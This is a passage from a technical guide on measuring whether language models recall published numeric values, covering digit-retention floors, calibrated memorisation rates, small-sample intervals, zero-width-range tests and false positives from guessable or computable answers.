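That still leaves a gap between 13.1% and 17.8%. Busch and colleagues attribute the whole excess to the distribution of the values, with a permutation test as further support. They also point out that recall would have carried over to the third digit, where retention fell to 7.6%. The third digit is good evidence against recall, but part of the gap may have another source. Nearly all of the excess came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also the only model whose QM7 answers correlated usefully with the true values (0.55). A model that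 estimates a number roughly right will match its second digit more often than a value picked at random from the list would.

A floor computed from the labels (the published values) can't correct for this, because it accounts for uneven digit frequencies but not for the link between each answer and its question. For the value 437, the effect of an estimator's accuracy is easy to calculate if we assume normally distributed errors and whole-number answers.

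| Typical error of the estimator | m₂/m₁ | m₃/m₂ | Three-digit match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 10% | 2% |
| 1% | 67% | 14% | 9% |
| 0.2% | 100% | 43% | 43% |

An estimator with a 1% error keeps two thirds of its matches at the first step without recalling anything, but only 14% at the second, which shows that it was estimating. With a 0.2% error, even the second step is misleading, and the evaluator needs a value with a fourth digit or a different kind of question. So the 10% floor is reliable only at a digit whose place value is small compared with the estimator's error. That may be the second digit for molecular properties, where errors are large, but for a slow-moving economic series it may be a digit that the statistical agency doesn't publish.

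### Recall in newer models

Six months later, *Molecular Déjà Vu* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) reported different results. It audited 22 leading models on 12 sets of molecular measurements and found that exact recall was widespread but depended heavily on the dataset. More than half of the models recalled published values on five of the sets, while recall on the other seven appeared only in isolated combinations of model and dataset.

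Each prompt in the audit names the dataset and instructs the model to give a molecule's published value to three significant figures. The audit flags a model-dataset pair when digit retention exceeds the label-derived floor by more than chance would explain.

Busch and colleagues ran the audit at the lowest level of reasoning effort and at a higher one, with the same molecules and prompt. The method flagged combinations 89% more often at the higher level, so 100 flags at the lowest level would correspond to 189 at the higher one. This fits the finding by Gekhman and colleagues that thinking helps a model retrieve facts it otherwise couldn't. If a model passes the audit at low effort, that doesn't show that it would pass at high effort.

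Another possible explanation is that more reasoning makes the estimates themselves more accurate. Since the floor comes from the labels alone, better estimates could set off flags without any recall. In *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) compared high and low reasoning effort on three datasets without signs of recall. Errors rose slightly in some cases and fell slightly in others, which suggests that this effect is small. The comparison isn't exact, though, because those models had worked examples in the prompt.

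This October 2026 study returned to the Delaney dataset under its other name, ESOL. It asked seven models once for the published solubility of each of 150 molecules, and scored the 113 values with at least three significant digits. The screen flagged six of the seven models.

| Model | Three-digit match rate on ESOL | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.2% | yes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19.5% | yes |
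| GPT-6 Astra | 18.6% | yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.4% | yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.6% | yes |
| GPT-6 Luna | 8.8% | yes |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 2.7% | no |

Estimation can't plausibly explain the top of this list. ESOL gives solubility on a logarithmic scale, typically to two decimals. Even with 976 other molecules and their solubilities in the prompt, Sonnet 5.5 had a typical error of 0.40 on the molecules whose values no model had recalled. An estimator that accurate would match a two-decimal value exactly about 1% of the time (0.4 × 0.01/0.40), but Sonnet matched 42 of 113 values.

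The models' errors also suggest recall. Busch and colleagues compared errors on the 63 molecules that at least one model had matched exactly with errors on the 50 that none had. Because the unmatched molecules might be harder to predict, the researchers ran the same comparison on TabPFN, a statistical model with no access to published values. TabPFN's error was 1.3 times as large on the unmatched molecules as on the matched ones, while the ratio was between 1.9 and 2.4 for the four language models with the highest match rates. These four models' stated uncertainty was also smaller on the matched molecules, though by less than the difference in error would justify.

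The screen flagged none of the seven models on lipophilicity, the 2025 antiviral data or BACE, a set of drug potencies. The team had chosen test molecules from these datasets that did not appear in seven large public collections of training text. About a third of the ESOL molecules did appear in those collections. The clean results show that the screen doesn't flag everything, but because of how the molecules were chosen, they are weaker evidence about the rest of each dataset.

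The October screen also shows how units can hide recall. Some models answered in moles per litre, but the dataset uses the logarithm of that figure, so a correct value of −2 came back as 0.01. Converting these answers raised Sonnet's match rate from 31.0% to 37.2% and its rank correlation with the published values from 0.27 to 0.94. Without the conversion, Sonnet would have seemed to recall about a third of the values and know little about the rest.

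### Newer models or a better prompt?

No model scored above 0.64% on the Delaney data in March, but one reached 37.2% in October. Both the prompt and the models had changed, so the increase alone doesn't show that newer models have memorised the dataset and older ones had not.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, in three sizes each | Claude Haiku and Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash |
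| Request | Predict the measured solubility in the Delaney dataset | Give the measured solubility as reported in that dataset, to three significant figures |
| Values scored | 872, five times each | 113, once each |
| Match rates | 0.14% to 0.64% | 2.7% to 37.2% |

The two studies have no models in common, and they word the question differently. The October prompt asks for a reported value and specifies its precision. The March prompt asked models to "predict" the value, so a model might have recalled −3.27 and answered −3.3, or not tried to recall anything. The October study also added a rule for converting units, but this accounts for only a few points of the difference.

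Some of the evidence favours the models as the main cause. The March prompts got exact values for atomic weights and boiling points from the older models, so their wording did not always prevent recall. GLM 5.3 Flash matched only three values in October, so the newer wording doesn't produce matches by itself. But atomic weights are far better known than the solubility of an obscure compound, and a prompt that works for atomic weights may fail for solubility. These studies do not separate the two causes, which would require running both prompts on both sets of models.

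An exact-match verdict applies only to the model, dataset and prompt tested. It was fair to conclude from the March results that language models had not memorised the Delaney data, but that conclusion would have been misleading about Sonnet 5.5.

### Subtracting the matches that need no memory

A floor from a formula or from the labels rests on assumptions about errors and digits. Measuring it on unseen material avoids most of them. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* does this for text and defines a calibrated memorisation rate:

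M = G − F

G is the share of training passages that the model reproduces, and F is the share of comparable unseen passages that it reproduces.

The test used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the training cutoff of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from the following year. The model read 50 tokens of each passage and had to continue it exactly. For ten-token endings, it succeeded on 7.54% of the earlier passages (G) and 1.84% of the later ones (F). Subtracting F from G gives a calibrated rate of 5.7%.

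For fifty-token endings, G was only 0.74%, but F was 0.04%. The longer target gives fewer matches, but nearly all of them come from memory. Likewise, moving from two digits to four in a figure lowers the match rate but lowers the floor much more.

The same subtraction works for an exact-match test, where G comes from the real questions and F from the negative control. The subtraction slightly understates recall because some recalled answers would have matched by luck anyway. Dividing M by 1 − F corrects for this and gives the formula used above for digit retention. The correction is negligible when F is a percent or two.

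The result depends on how well the controls match the real questions, and the antiviral potencies are a poor match for solubility. The median correlation between the models' answers and the true values was 0.37 for the potencies and 0.78 for the Delaney solubilities, so the models were much better at estimating solubility and would match more of its values by luck. It would therefore be wrong to subtract 0.13% from 0.33% and call the remaining 0.2% memorised. Solubilities measured after the cutoff would make a better control.

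A well-matched control also catches some faults in the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* includes a deliberately absurd case in which the prompt contains the passage and asks the model to repeat it. The model repeats seen and unseen passages equally often, so the difference between the two rates is zero. Similarly, a question about a share index that supplies the previous two days' levels would raise G and F together if the control questions also supplied those levels.

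Contaminated controls make the calibrated rate too low. If some "unseen" passages were in the training data, F goes up and M goes down. This happened with the fifty-token endings, where the only match among the unseen passages turned out to be text from the training data.

The calibrated rate describes a whole batch and doesn't show which matches happened by chance. To test a single passage, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* compares the probability the model gives to the true ending with the probabilities it gives to the endings of N unseen passages. If c of the unseen endings score at least as high as the true one, the p-value (the chance of a rank at least this high without memory) is (1 + c)/(N + 1). With 45 unseen passages, the p-value can't fall below 1/46, about 2%, however strong the memory is. An exact match is only a yes or a no, so it can't be used to rank endings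 this way, and an evaluator who sees only a model's answers can usually draw conclusions only about the batch.

### Confidence limits for small samples

Many exact-match tests have a hundred questions or fewer, because good questions and good controls are scarce. The textbook 95% interval for a match rate p from n questions, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) and is unreliable for tests this small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that with 100 questions, such intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. The formula fails when there are no matches, because it gives an interval of zero width at zero.

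*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* recommends a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For the invented test with 61 matches in 200 answers, the Wilson interval runs from 25% to 37%. For Sonnet's 42 matches in 113, it runs from 29% to 46%, far above any plausible floor. For GLM 5.3 Flash's three matches, it runs from 0.9% to 7.5%. A "not flagged" result for GLM is therefore consistent with it having recalled nothing or several percent of the dataset.

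When no answer matches, a quick upper limit on the match rate is 3/n. For example, *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether it recalled each of 180 research papers. To check whether it also remembered the results, the study asked for the size of the main effect as Cohen's d, a standard scale for differences between groups. The model said it recalled 14 papers, but none of its 14 figures came within 0.20 of the published value.

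Three divided by 14 is 21%, so the result is compatible with a model that can recall the effect for one in five of the papers it recognises. Effects in this field are often modest, and a model that always guessed 0.4 would probably land within 0.20 of some of them. The complete absence of near misses is therefore a reason to check the signs, the scale and the extraction of the answers before drawing conclusions from the zero.

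Repeating a question adds less evidence than asking a new one. In the March study, four of GPT-5 nano's ten two-digit matches on the antiviral data also matched at the third digit, a retention of 40% on values it could not have seen. The team asked each question five times, so all four matches could have come from one molecule on which the model repeated a lucky answer. Busch and colleagues later calculated intervals for retention on the boiling points by resampling the 45 compounds rather than the individual answers. On their simplest prompt with examples, GPT-5 nano's retention at the first step was 66%, with an interval from 52% to 77%. Treating the ten repeats of each question as separate evidence would have made that interval much too narrow.

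Testing many models on many datasets also produces false flags. With 22 models and 12 datasets, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 13 of the 264 combinations even if no model had memorised anything. The screen in the September and October studies therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values and requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows, so that only a small share of the flags should be false. An evaluator who tries several prompts or levels of precision and reports the most striking result needs the same correction.

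## Running the zero-width-range test

When a prompt requires a range for Apple's 2022 revenue, a model that has recalled the figure with high confidence should answer "$394.3 billion to $394.3 billion". A model that has estimated the figure should give two different ends, because its estimate could be too high or too low. The zero-width rate is the share of ranges whose two ends are the same.

A model that gives a zero-width range claims to know the value, but the range doesn't prove that it does. At 95% confidence, the claim makes sense only if the model gives that exact value at least a 95% chance. A model that is estimating can rarely be that sure. If its errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, its 95% range should be about 3.9 × s wide, so the range fits inside one unit of the last published digit only if s is about a quarter of that unit or less. The last digit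 of Apple's revenue represents $0.1 billion, so s would have to be below about $26 million, or 0.006% of the total.

Coarse questions weaken the test. If the prompt asks for the US unemployment rate to the nearest whole percent, an estimator with a typical error of a quarter of a point could reasonably give the same number for both ends of its range. Overconfidence weakens the test too, since models often give ranges much narrower than their errors warrant. The evaluator therefore has to measure how often a model gives zero-width ranges for values it can't have recalled.

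### Collecting and scoring the ranges

Stating a confidence level in the prompt also affects how wide the ranges are. In *QuantSightBench*, GPT-5.4's ranges contained the true value 75.3% of the time when it was asked for 90% ranges, and 68.2% of the time when no level was stated. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure fell from 73.6% to 67.0%. Both figures fell because the models tended to give narrower ranges without a stated level. The models were forecasting with a news search tool, so the effect may differ for published facts. Still, leaving out the level could produce zero-width ranges even when a model hasn't recalled the fact.

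Asking again at other confidence levels gives a further check. A firmly recalled value should have a zero-width range at both 50% and 99% confidence, while the range around an estimate should widen as the requested confidence rises. Models widen their ranges, but by too little, so this check will miss some estimates.

The evaluator also needs to choose a rounding rule before seeing any results. A strict rule counts a range as zero-width only if both ends are the same number in the same units. A tolerant rule allows a gap of one unit in the last published digit. "$394.25 billion to $394.35 billion" fails the strict rule but passes the tolerant one, which seems right because the range covers just the values that round to $394.3 billion. Reporting the zero-width rate under both rules shows whether the choice of rule affects the result.

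For ranges that are narrow but not zero-width, the useful measure is the width divided by the size of the quantity. A range from $390 billion to $400 billion is about 2.5% wide, but a $10 billion range for a company with $12 billion in revenue is about 83% wide. *QuantSightBench* divides by the true value. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) divides by the model's own point estimate, which also works for invented companies that have no true value. Neither method works for quantities that can be close to zero, such as solubility on a logarithmic scale, so it is better to compare the raw widths for those.

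Unusable replies can distort the zero-width rate. Hobor and colleagues asked eleven models for a value and a 95% range on 400 population statistics, and the share of replies without three usable numbers ranged from 0% to 88.8%. The highest share came from DeepSeek-Reasoner at low reasoning effort, which used up its 2,000-token limit on thinking and returned nothing. Most of the other unusable replies were refusals or requests for clarification. At low effort, some models answered fewer questions, and mostly easier ones. A zero-width rate that excludes unusable replies may therefore describe only the easy questions, so the evaluator should report how many questions the model left unanswered.

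Hobor and colleagues also found that ranges became relatively wider at higher reasoning effort without containing the true value more often. Higher effort might therefore lower the zero-width rate, even though the digit-based audit in *Molecular Déjà Vu* flagged more recall at higher effort.

The test needs zero-width rates for three sets of questions: the real ones, the positive controls and the negative controls. The population statistics can supply unpublished values for the negative controls. One question is what percentage of people from Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. Hobor and colleagues computed this figure from raw survey responses, and no published source should contain it. Other statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes, look less safe to use because they may have been published.

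### Four combinations of answer and range

Each question has one of four combinations of results on the two tests, and each combination can be explained with or without recall.

| Answer | Range | If the model recalled a value | If it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Zero width | It retrieved the published value and is sure of it | It calculated the value from other figures, or guessed an easy one too confidently |
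| Exact | Wider | It retrieved the value but gave a range because the prompt asked for one | It estimated well, or was lucky |
| Not exact | Zero width | It retrieved a different value, such as another year's | It made up a figure and stated it with false certainty |
| Not exact | Wider | It retrieved a blurred value, or several conflicting ones | It estimated |

An exact answer with a zero-width range is the best evidence of recall that the two tests can give, as long as the value is hard to guess and the model rarely gives zero-width ranges on the negative controls.

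When a model gives an exact answer but a wider range, the interpretation depends on the coincidence floor, which is the chance of matching the figure by luck. That chance is very low for a four-digit figure such as Apple's revenue. If a model answers "$394.3 billion" and then gives a range of $380 billion to $410 billion, it is far more likely to have recalled the figure and given a cautious range than to have guessed correctly. An evaluator could infer very little from the same pattern for an unemployment rate of 4.1%, because that figure is much easier to guess.

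When a wrong answer comes with a zero-width range, the evaluator should check whether the value appears elsewhere in the published record. A model asked for Apple's 2022 revenue might reply "$365.8 billion to $365.8 billion", which is the 2021 figure. It has recalled a real number but attached it to the wrong year. A model could also recall a statistic as first published, before it was revised. If the wrong values don't appear in any published source, the model is probably inventing them.

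A wrong answer with a wider range usually means the model estimated, but approximate recall produces the same pattern, and these two tests can't distinguish them.

### How much one zero-width range should count

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model recalled a value, given that it has produced a zero-width range:

P(recall | zero width) = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Here p is the probability of recall before seeing the range, a is the zero-width rate on the positive controls, and b is the rate on the negative controls.

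Take the invented exact-match test in which digit retention suggested that the model had recalled about 60 of 200 values. Before looking at any range, the chance that the model recalled a particular value is 30%. Suppose the model gives zero-width ranges for 80% of the positive controls and 8% of the negative ones. A zero-width range then raises the probability of recall to

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.08) = 0.24 / 0.296 ≈ 81%.

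If the model gives zero-width ranges for 40% of the negative controls, the same observation raises the probability to only 0.24/0.52, or 46%. The range is identical in both cases, and the probabilities differ only because of how often the model gives zero-width ranges for things it can't know. An evaluator who skipped the negative controls could not tell which case applied.

If 80% of recalled answers and 8% of reasoned answers have zero-width ranges, a wider range lowers the probability of recall from 30% to about 9%.

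These results are only as accurate as the control rates. If the 8% comes from 4 zero-width ranges on 50 negative controls, its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 3% to 19%, and the 81% could be anything from about 65% to 92%. The positive controls are also usually more famous facts than those in the real questions. A model may give a zero-width range for the atomic weight of carbon but a wider one for a mid-sized company's revenue, even if it has recalled both. If recalled company figures come with zero-width ranges only 40% of the time, the 81% drops to 68%.

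Repeated zero-width ranges aren't independent evidence, just as repeated exact matches aren't, because a model that wrongly gives a zero-width range once will probably do so again. Applying the rule again for a second such range would raise the probability to 98%, which the repeat doesn't justify.

The control rates also give an estimate for the whole batch. If a share r of the values were recalled, the zero-width rate on the real questions should be r·a + (1 − r)·b. Solving for r gives

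r = (rate on real questions − b) / (a − b).

With a rate of 30% on the real questions, r is 22/72, or 31%, close to the 30% from digit retention. If b were 40%, r would be negative. That would mean the controls don't suit the questions, perhaps because the model is more prone to express certainty about an invented company than a real one.

### Narrower ranges on well-known benchmarks

No published study appears to report zero-width rates for language models, so the 80% and 8% above are invented. The test has only indirect support, from experiments on whether models give narrower ranges, or state less uncertainty, for values that may have been in their training data.

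In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026) asked eight models to predict how well causal-discovery algorithms would perform. These algorithms take a table of data and produce a network showing which variables influence which. Nine of the 13 datasets were benchmarks that researchers have written about for years. The other four came from synthetic networks that the team generated for the study, so no model could have read about them. For each combination of dataset and algorithm, the models predicted a range for each of four performance scores, and the team compared these ranges with the average scores from 100 actual runs.

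The average range was 4.34 wide for the benchmarks and 9.83 for the synthetic networks, and all eight models gave narrower ranges for the benchmarks. Venkatesh and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had memorised benchmark results.

However, the averages mix very different scales. Three of the scores, such as precision (the share of the reported links that are real), always lie between 0 and 1. The fourth, structural Hamming distance, counts the links you would have to add, remove or reverse to correct the network, and it can reach the hundreds. Since the other three ranges can't be wider than 1, an overall average of 4.34 means that the ranges for this distance averaged at least 14.4. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on this distance, which grows with the size of the network.

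The synthetic networks were also bigger, averaging 38 variables compared with 21 for the benchmarks. Recall was impossible for the synthetic networks, but their average range width still rose sevenfold with size, from 2.55 at 12 variables to 18.08 at 60. A simple curve through those two points makes width proportional to the number of variables raised to the power 1.2. Applied to all 13 networks, the curve predicts that size alone would make the synthetic ranges about 1.9 times as wide as the benchmark ranges. The actual ratio was 2.3, so size can account for most of the gap.

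Two small networks allow a closer comparison: Asia, a famous benchmark with 8 variables, and a synthetic network with 12. On the three scores that run from 0 to 1, the models' ranges were slightly wider for Asia, averaging 0.19 against 0.17. On the distance score, the average width was 5.2 for Asia and 9.7 for the synthetic network. Most of that difference disappears when each width is divided by the midpoint of its range, which gives averages of 0.84 and 0.96.

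Claude Opus 4.6 fits the memory explanation worst. Memorised results should have made its benchmark ranges both narrower and more accurate than its synthetic ones. The benchmark ranges were about a quarter as wide, a greater narrowing than for any other model, but they contained the true average only 36% of the time, compared with 47% for the synthetic ranges. The other seven models' benchmark ranges were more accurate than their synthetic ones.

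Any sign of memory in this data may be in where the ranges lie rather than in how wide they are. For LiNGAM, an algorithm that assumes linear relationships, the models predicted a precision between 0.30 and 0.49 on Asia and between 0.75 and 0.91 on the synthetic network. The true precision was about 0.26 on both. The models may have recalled that LiNGAM does badly on Asia, or inferred it from the type of data, which some of the prompts mentioned.

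Venkatesh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other explanations for the narrower ranges. Their results also can't be used to calculate zero-width rates, because they averaged the ends of each range over three prompts. If one prompt produced a zero-width range but either of the others produced a wider one, the averaged range would not have zero width.

### Stated uncertainty on memorised molecules

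The October 2026 molecule study gives better evidence because Busch and colleagues could compare molecules whose published solubility at least one model had recalled with molecules whose published solubility none had recalled. They asked each model for a predicted solubility and a standard deviation, so that the measured value would fall within one standard deviation of the prediction about 68% of the time. They then divided each prediction's error by its standard deviation. The table shows the root mean square of these ratios, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large values. A figure of 1 means the errors were about as large as the standard deviations, and a figure below 1 means they were smaller.

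| Model | Recalled molecules | Never-recalled molecules | Never-recalled ÷ recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.42 | 1.27 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.51 | 1.22 | 2.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.52 | 1.06 | 2.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.9 |
| TabPFN (no access to published values) | 0.92 | 1.36 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.87 | 1.11 | 1.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.04 | 1.22 | 1.2 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.1 |

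Every language model's stated uncertainty was lower on the recalled molecules than on the others, as expected under the zero-width-range test. But this includes GLM 5.3 Flash, which matched only three published values, so part of the reduction must come from the recalled molecules being easier to predict.

The gap between the two columns is widest for the four models with the highest match rates. Sonnet's typical error on the recalled molecules was less than half the error it predicted. If its uncertainty had fully reflected recall, the two figures would have been about equal. A model can evidently retrieve a value and still give an uncertainty suited to an estimate, so the zero-width-range test will probably miss a good deal of recall.

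How much the test misses may depend on the prompt. This prompt asked for a prediction and supplied 976 other molecules with their solubilities, which encourages a model to estimate. Asking for the published value might produce smaller uncertainties. The grouping also makes the contrast less clear, because a molecule counts as recalled for every model if any one of them matched it. Sonnet matched only 42 of the 63 molecules counted as recalled.

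Busch and colleagues raised any stated uncertainty below 0.01 to 0.01 before scoring, which stops the ratios from becoming infinite but removes the zeros that this test would count. They released the models' raw replies, so another researcher could still count the zeros.

### Repeating the question

An evaluator can measure a model's uncertainty by asking for a range and recording its width (the stated width). As *LLMs are Overconfident* describes, an evaluator can also ask the same question many times and measure how much the answers vary (the sampled spread). A recalled value should come back the same each time, whatever range the model gives.

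A third method uses the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. *LLMs are Overconfident* collects the most probable integers until their combined probability passes the chosen confidence level. If one integer is enough to pass it, the range has zero width. The method doesn't rely on the model's self-report, but it needs access to the probabilities. The study could get these in enough detail from only one of its three commercial models, GPT-4o mini. The method also uses only the first token of the answer, so it suits short whole numbers better than figures such as $394.3 billion.

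Busch and colleagues asked for each prediction three times and took the standard deviation of the answers as the sampled spread. For every combination of dataset, model and number of examples in the prompt, they checked whether stated uncertainty or sampled spread was better at ranking the molecules by size of error. Sampled spread did better in 24 of 42 combinations on the memorised ESOL dataset, but in only 8 of 126 on the three datasets without signs of recall.

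This pattern makes sense if the models repeated recalled values exactly but still stated some uncertainty about them. For Sonnet with 976 examples, sampled spread had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the size of the error, compared with 0.40 for stated uncertainty. Combining the two measures improved the ranking in all 42 ESOL cells, but by a median of only 0.03, and the median change on the other datasets was zero.

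These repeats also give the nearest thing to a published zero-width rate. Sonnet gave three identical predictions for 38% of the recalled molecules and 18% of the never-recalled ones. With a 30% starting probability of recall, Bayes' rule gives 48% after three identical answers, well below the 81% in the invented example. Identical answers are weak evidence here because a model can also repeat an estimate, especially if it rounds to a familiar value such as −3.5. Three repeats are also very few, and running more would reduce the accidental agreement.

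The repeats have to be separate calls. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested prompts that ask for five estimates in one reply. One example describes Tomasz, a birdwatcher who spends his weekends hiking, and asks how likely he is to both drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. Asked directly, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2%. Asked for five weighted estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. These estimates are not independent samples, because the model had the earlier ones in its context when it wrote each new one. Asking for five estimates also encourages the model to give different numbers, so the spread may reflect the request more than any doubt.

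Asking for a lower and an upper value may have a similar effect. Measuring the spread across repeated calls avoids this because each call asks for one number. The evaluator should leave the temperature at its default for these calls, as Busch and colleagues did, because lowering it makes estimates more repetitive too.

### Facts with more than one published value

The test assumes that a fact has a single settled value. The number of bird species has no such value, because it depends on the list and the year. eBird (2023), a bird-recording project of the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, recognised 11,017 species. A year later, eBird (2024) recognised 11,145. Splitting existing species added 141, merging others removed 16, and only three were newly recognised in their own right. Audubon's *Bird Names & Taxonomy* reported in November 2026 that the latest update had split the Willet and the Marsh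 Wren.

A model that had memorised both totals might give a range of 11,017 to 11,145. The zero-width-range test would count it as an estimator, even though it had recalled each figure perfectly. Comparing both ends of the range with older published values would reveal the recall.

*A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy* (DanRKAlex, 2026) used bird counts because a model should know roughly how many species a group contains, but should also have some doubt because the lists keep changing. The experiment asked six models from OpenAI and Anthropic 54 questions each about how many species belong to a genus, a family (a group of genera) or an order (a group of families). Some of these groups were stable and others were under dispute. The models weren't told which list would supply the correct answers.

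Each model gave a 10th, a 50th and a 90th percentile. The true count has a 10% chance of falling below the 10th percentile, so the 10th and 90th form an 80% range. The 50th is the point answer. In this format, a zero-width range is three identical numbers. Small groups make poor test questions because a model with only a rough idea of a genus might still be 80% sure that it contains exactly three species, and could fairly answer 3, 3 and 3.

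You can check a model's answers without a published count by asking about nested groups, because a genus can't contain more species than its family, or a family more than its order. The experiment asked about each group in a separate session, so a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. Only two answers broke the rule, both from Claude Haiku 4.5. If a model gave zero-width ranges for a genus and its family and the genus count was larger, at least one of those exact counts would have to be wrong, unless the model had taken them from different lists.

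Claude Opus 4.8 had the best percentile estimates on disputed groups such as *Accipiter*, a genus of hawks, while Claude Sonnet 5 did best on undisputed ones. These rankings are tentative, since by DanRKAlex's own estimate it would take more than 3,000 questions to separate the two models reliably.

The experiment also shows that an average can mislead. GPT-4o looked like the best-calibrated model on one overall measure because it stated nearly the same confidence everywhere, and that confidence happened to match its overall accuracy. A model that gives ranges of similar relative width on every question could look well calibrated in the same way, although the evaluator couldn't use the widths to identify which values it had recalled. The evaluator can detect this by comparing the real questions with both sets of controls, because all three sets would have similar widths.

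As with revised economic figures, the question can specify a version, for example "according to version 15.2 of the IOC World Bird List", which DanRKAlex used for scoring. If a model gives a wide range when the question names no list and a zero-width range when it does, the wide range probably reflected differences between lists. If the range stays wide even with a list named, the model may be estimating, or may not remember which count belongs to which list.

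Evaluators could use ElephantBench, introduced in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), to study questions on which published sources disagree. Each of its 1,094 questions has several verified answers. Reviewers kept a question only if every answer had a source and all the answers concerned the same attribute of the same subject. The scoring distinguishes complete recall from partial recall, in which a model produces only some of the published answers. A zero-width range on one of these questions would suggest that the model had retrieved one published value and missed the others, or had invented a value.

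## When exact or zero-width answers are not recall

A model can match a published value or give a zero-width range without recalling anything. These false positives can come from the question, the prompt, or the model's habits.

### Answers that are easy to guess

Suppose an evaluator asks how many directors sat on the audit committee of each of 200 companies in 2022, and the plausible answers range from three to seven. A model that picks one of these five numbers at random matches about 40 of the 200 answers without recalling any of them. A model that always gives the most common size may do better. If half the committees have four members, it matches 100.

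One match is weak evidence of recall when the answer is easy to guess. If the starting probability that the model recalled the value is 30%, and a recalled value always matches, then a match raises that probability to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 68%, when guesses succeed one time in five, and to only 46% when they succeed half the time. For Apple's revenue, where an estimate with a 5% error matches all four digits about once in 500 tries, a match raises it above 99%.

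An evaluator can detect this kind of guessing from the wrong answers. A model that always answers "four" is right only about committees of four, while a model that recalls the numbers should also be right about some committees of unusual size. The evaluator can score the unusual committees separately or, better, ask about something with more possible values, such as the committee's total pay in dollars.

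Rounding also reduces the number of plausible answers. *One Size Fits None* (2026) asked models for investment advice, and between 89% and 100% of the percentages they assigned to assets were multiples of 5. The prompt didn't ask for round figures, and an even spread would give 20%. With web search on, the share fell to 63–69% for the GPT-5.4 models, but only to 96% for GPT-4o. *CBEval* (2024) found the same preference for round numbers when a model graded 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100.

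A model that estimates a percentage to be between 10 and 30, and answers only in multiples of 5, is choosing among five values instead of 21 whole numbers. It will match roughly a fifth of the published values that are multiples of 5 and none of the others. If all of its exact matches are round values such as 25%, and it never matches values such as 23%, it is probably guessing.

The label-derived floor doesn't fully correct for this, because it assumes that the digits in the model's answers are distributed like the published ones. If p_d is the share of published values with digit d in some position, and q_d is the share of the model's answers with that digit there, unrelated answers match at a rate of

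floor = Σ p_d × q_d

Suppose 30% of the published values have zero as their third digit, but 80% of the model's answers do, and the other digits are equally common in each set. The published values alone give a floor of 14%, while the formula gives 26%. A simple way to account for both digit distributions is to shuffle the published values among questions with answers of similar size and count the matches again.

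The habits also depend on the task. When *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) asked models to choose a number freely, those with instruction tuning (extra training that teaches a model to follow requests) avoided round numbers, but the untuned versions did not. *Benford's Curse* (2025) found that models produce too many small digits, especially at the first digit they get wrong. If all ten digits are equally common among the published values, the formula above gives a floor of 10% whichever digits the model favors, so this bias makes no difference.

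### Answers that can be computed from the question

The SMILES string for ethanol is CCO, which stands for two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom. The notation leaves out the six hydrogens, but a chemist can fill them in, and the molecular weight follows:

2 × 12.011 + 6 × 1.008 + 15.999 = 46.069

A model that does this sum will match the published value exactly and can justifiably give a zero-width range. Both tests then suggest recall, though the model may never have seen ethanol's weight.

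Joe, Song and Chang (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Learning in Large Language Models for Molecular Property Regression*, tested seven language models on 56 tasks with transformed target values. The models predicted raw molecular weight almost perfectly but did worse when the target was a nonlinear function of the original value. Conventional machine-learning methods declined less and overtook them. Joe and colleagues attribute the near-perfect scores to shortcut cues. Busch and colleagues give the example of counting tokens, which works because heavier molecules tend to have longer strings.

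The drop shows that the models were not simply learning a rule from the examples in the prompt, but it doesn't show whether they calculated or recalled the weights, because a model that had memorised molecular weights would also do worse once the target changed. An evaluator can test this by writing strings for large molecules that no database lists. A model that calculates should do about as well on these as on listed molecules of the same size, while a model that recalls will lose its exact matches.

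Busch and colleagues tested how well a very simple calculation can predict molecular properties. They counted the characters in each SMILES string and used the counts to fit a ridge regression on 1,000 molecules. The predictions had a correlation of 0.90 with the QM7 energies, 0.89 with the Delaney solubilities and 0.40 with lipophilicity.

Predictions that correlate at 0.90 with the true values still have a typical error of √(1 − 0.90²), or 44% of the values' standard deviation, which is much too large to get the third digit right except by luck. Molecular weight is different because it can be calculated from the chemical formula with almost no error. The evaluator should therefore check whether a calculation can reach the precision the test requires, not just whether it predicts the value well.

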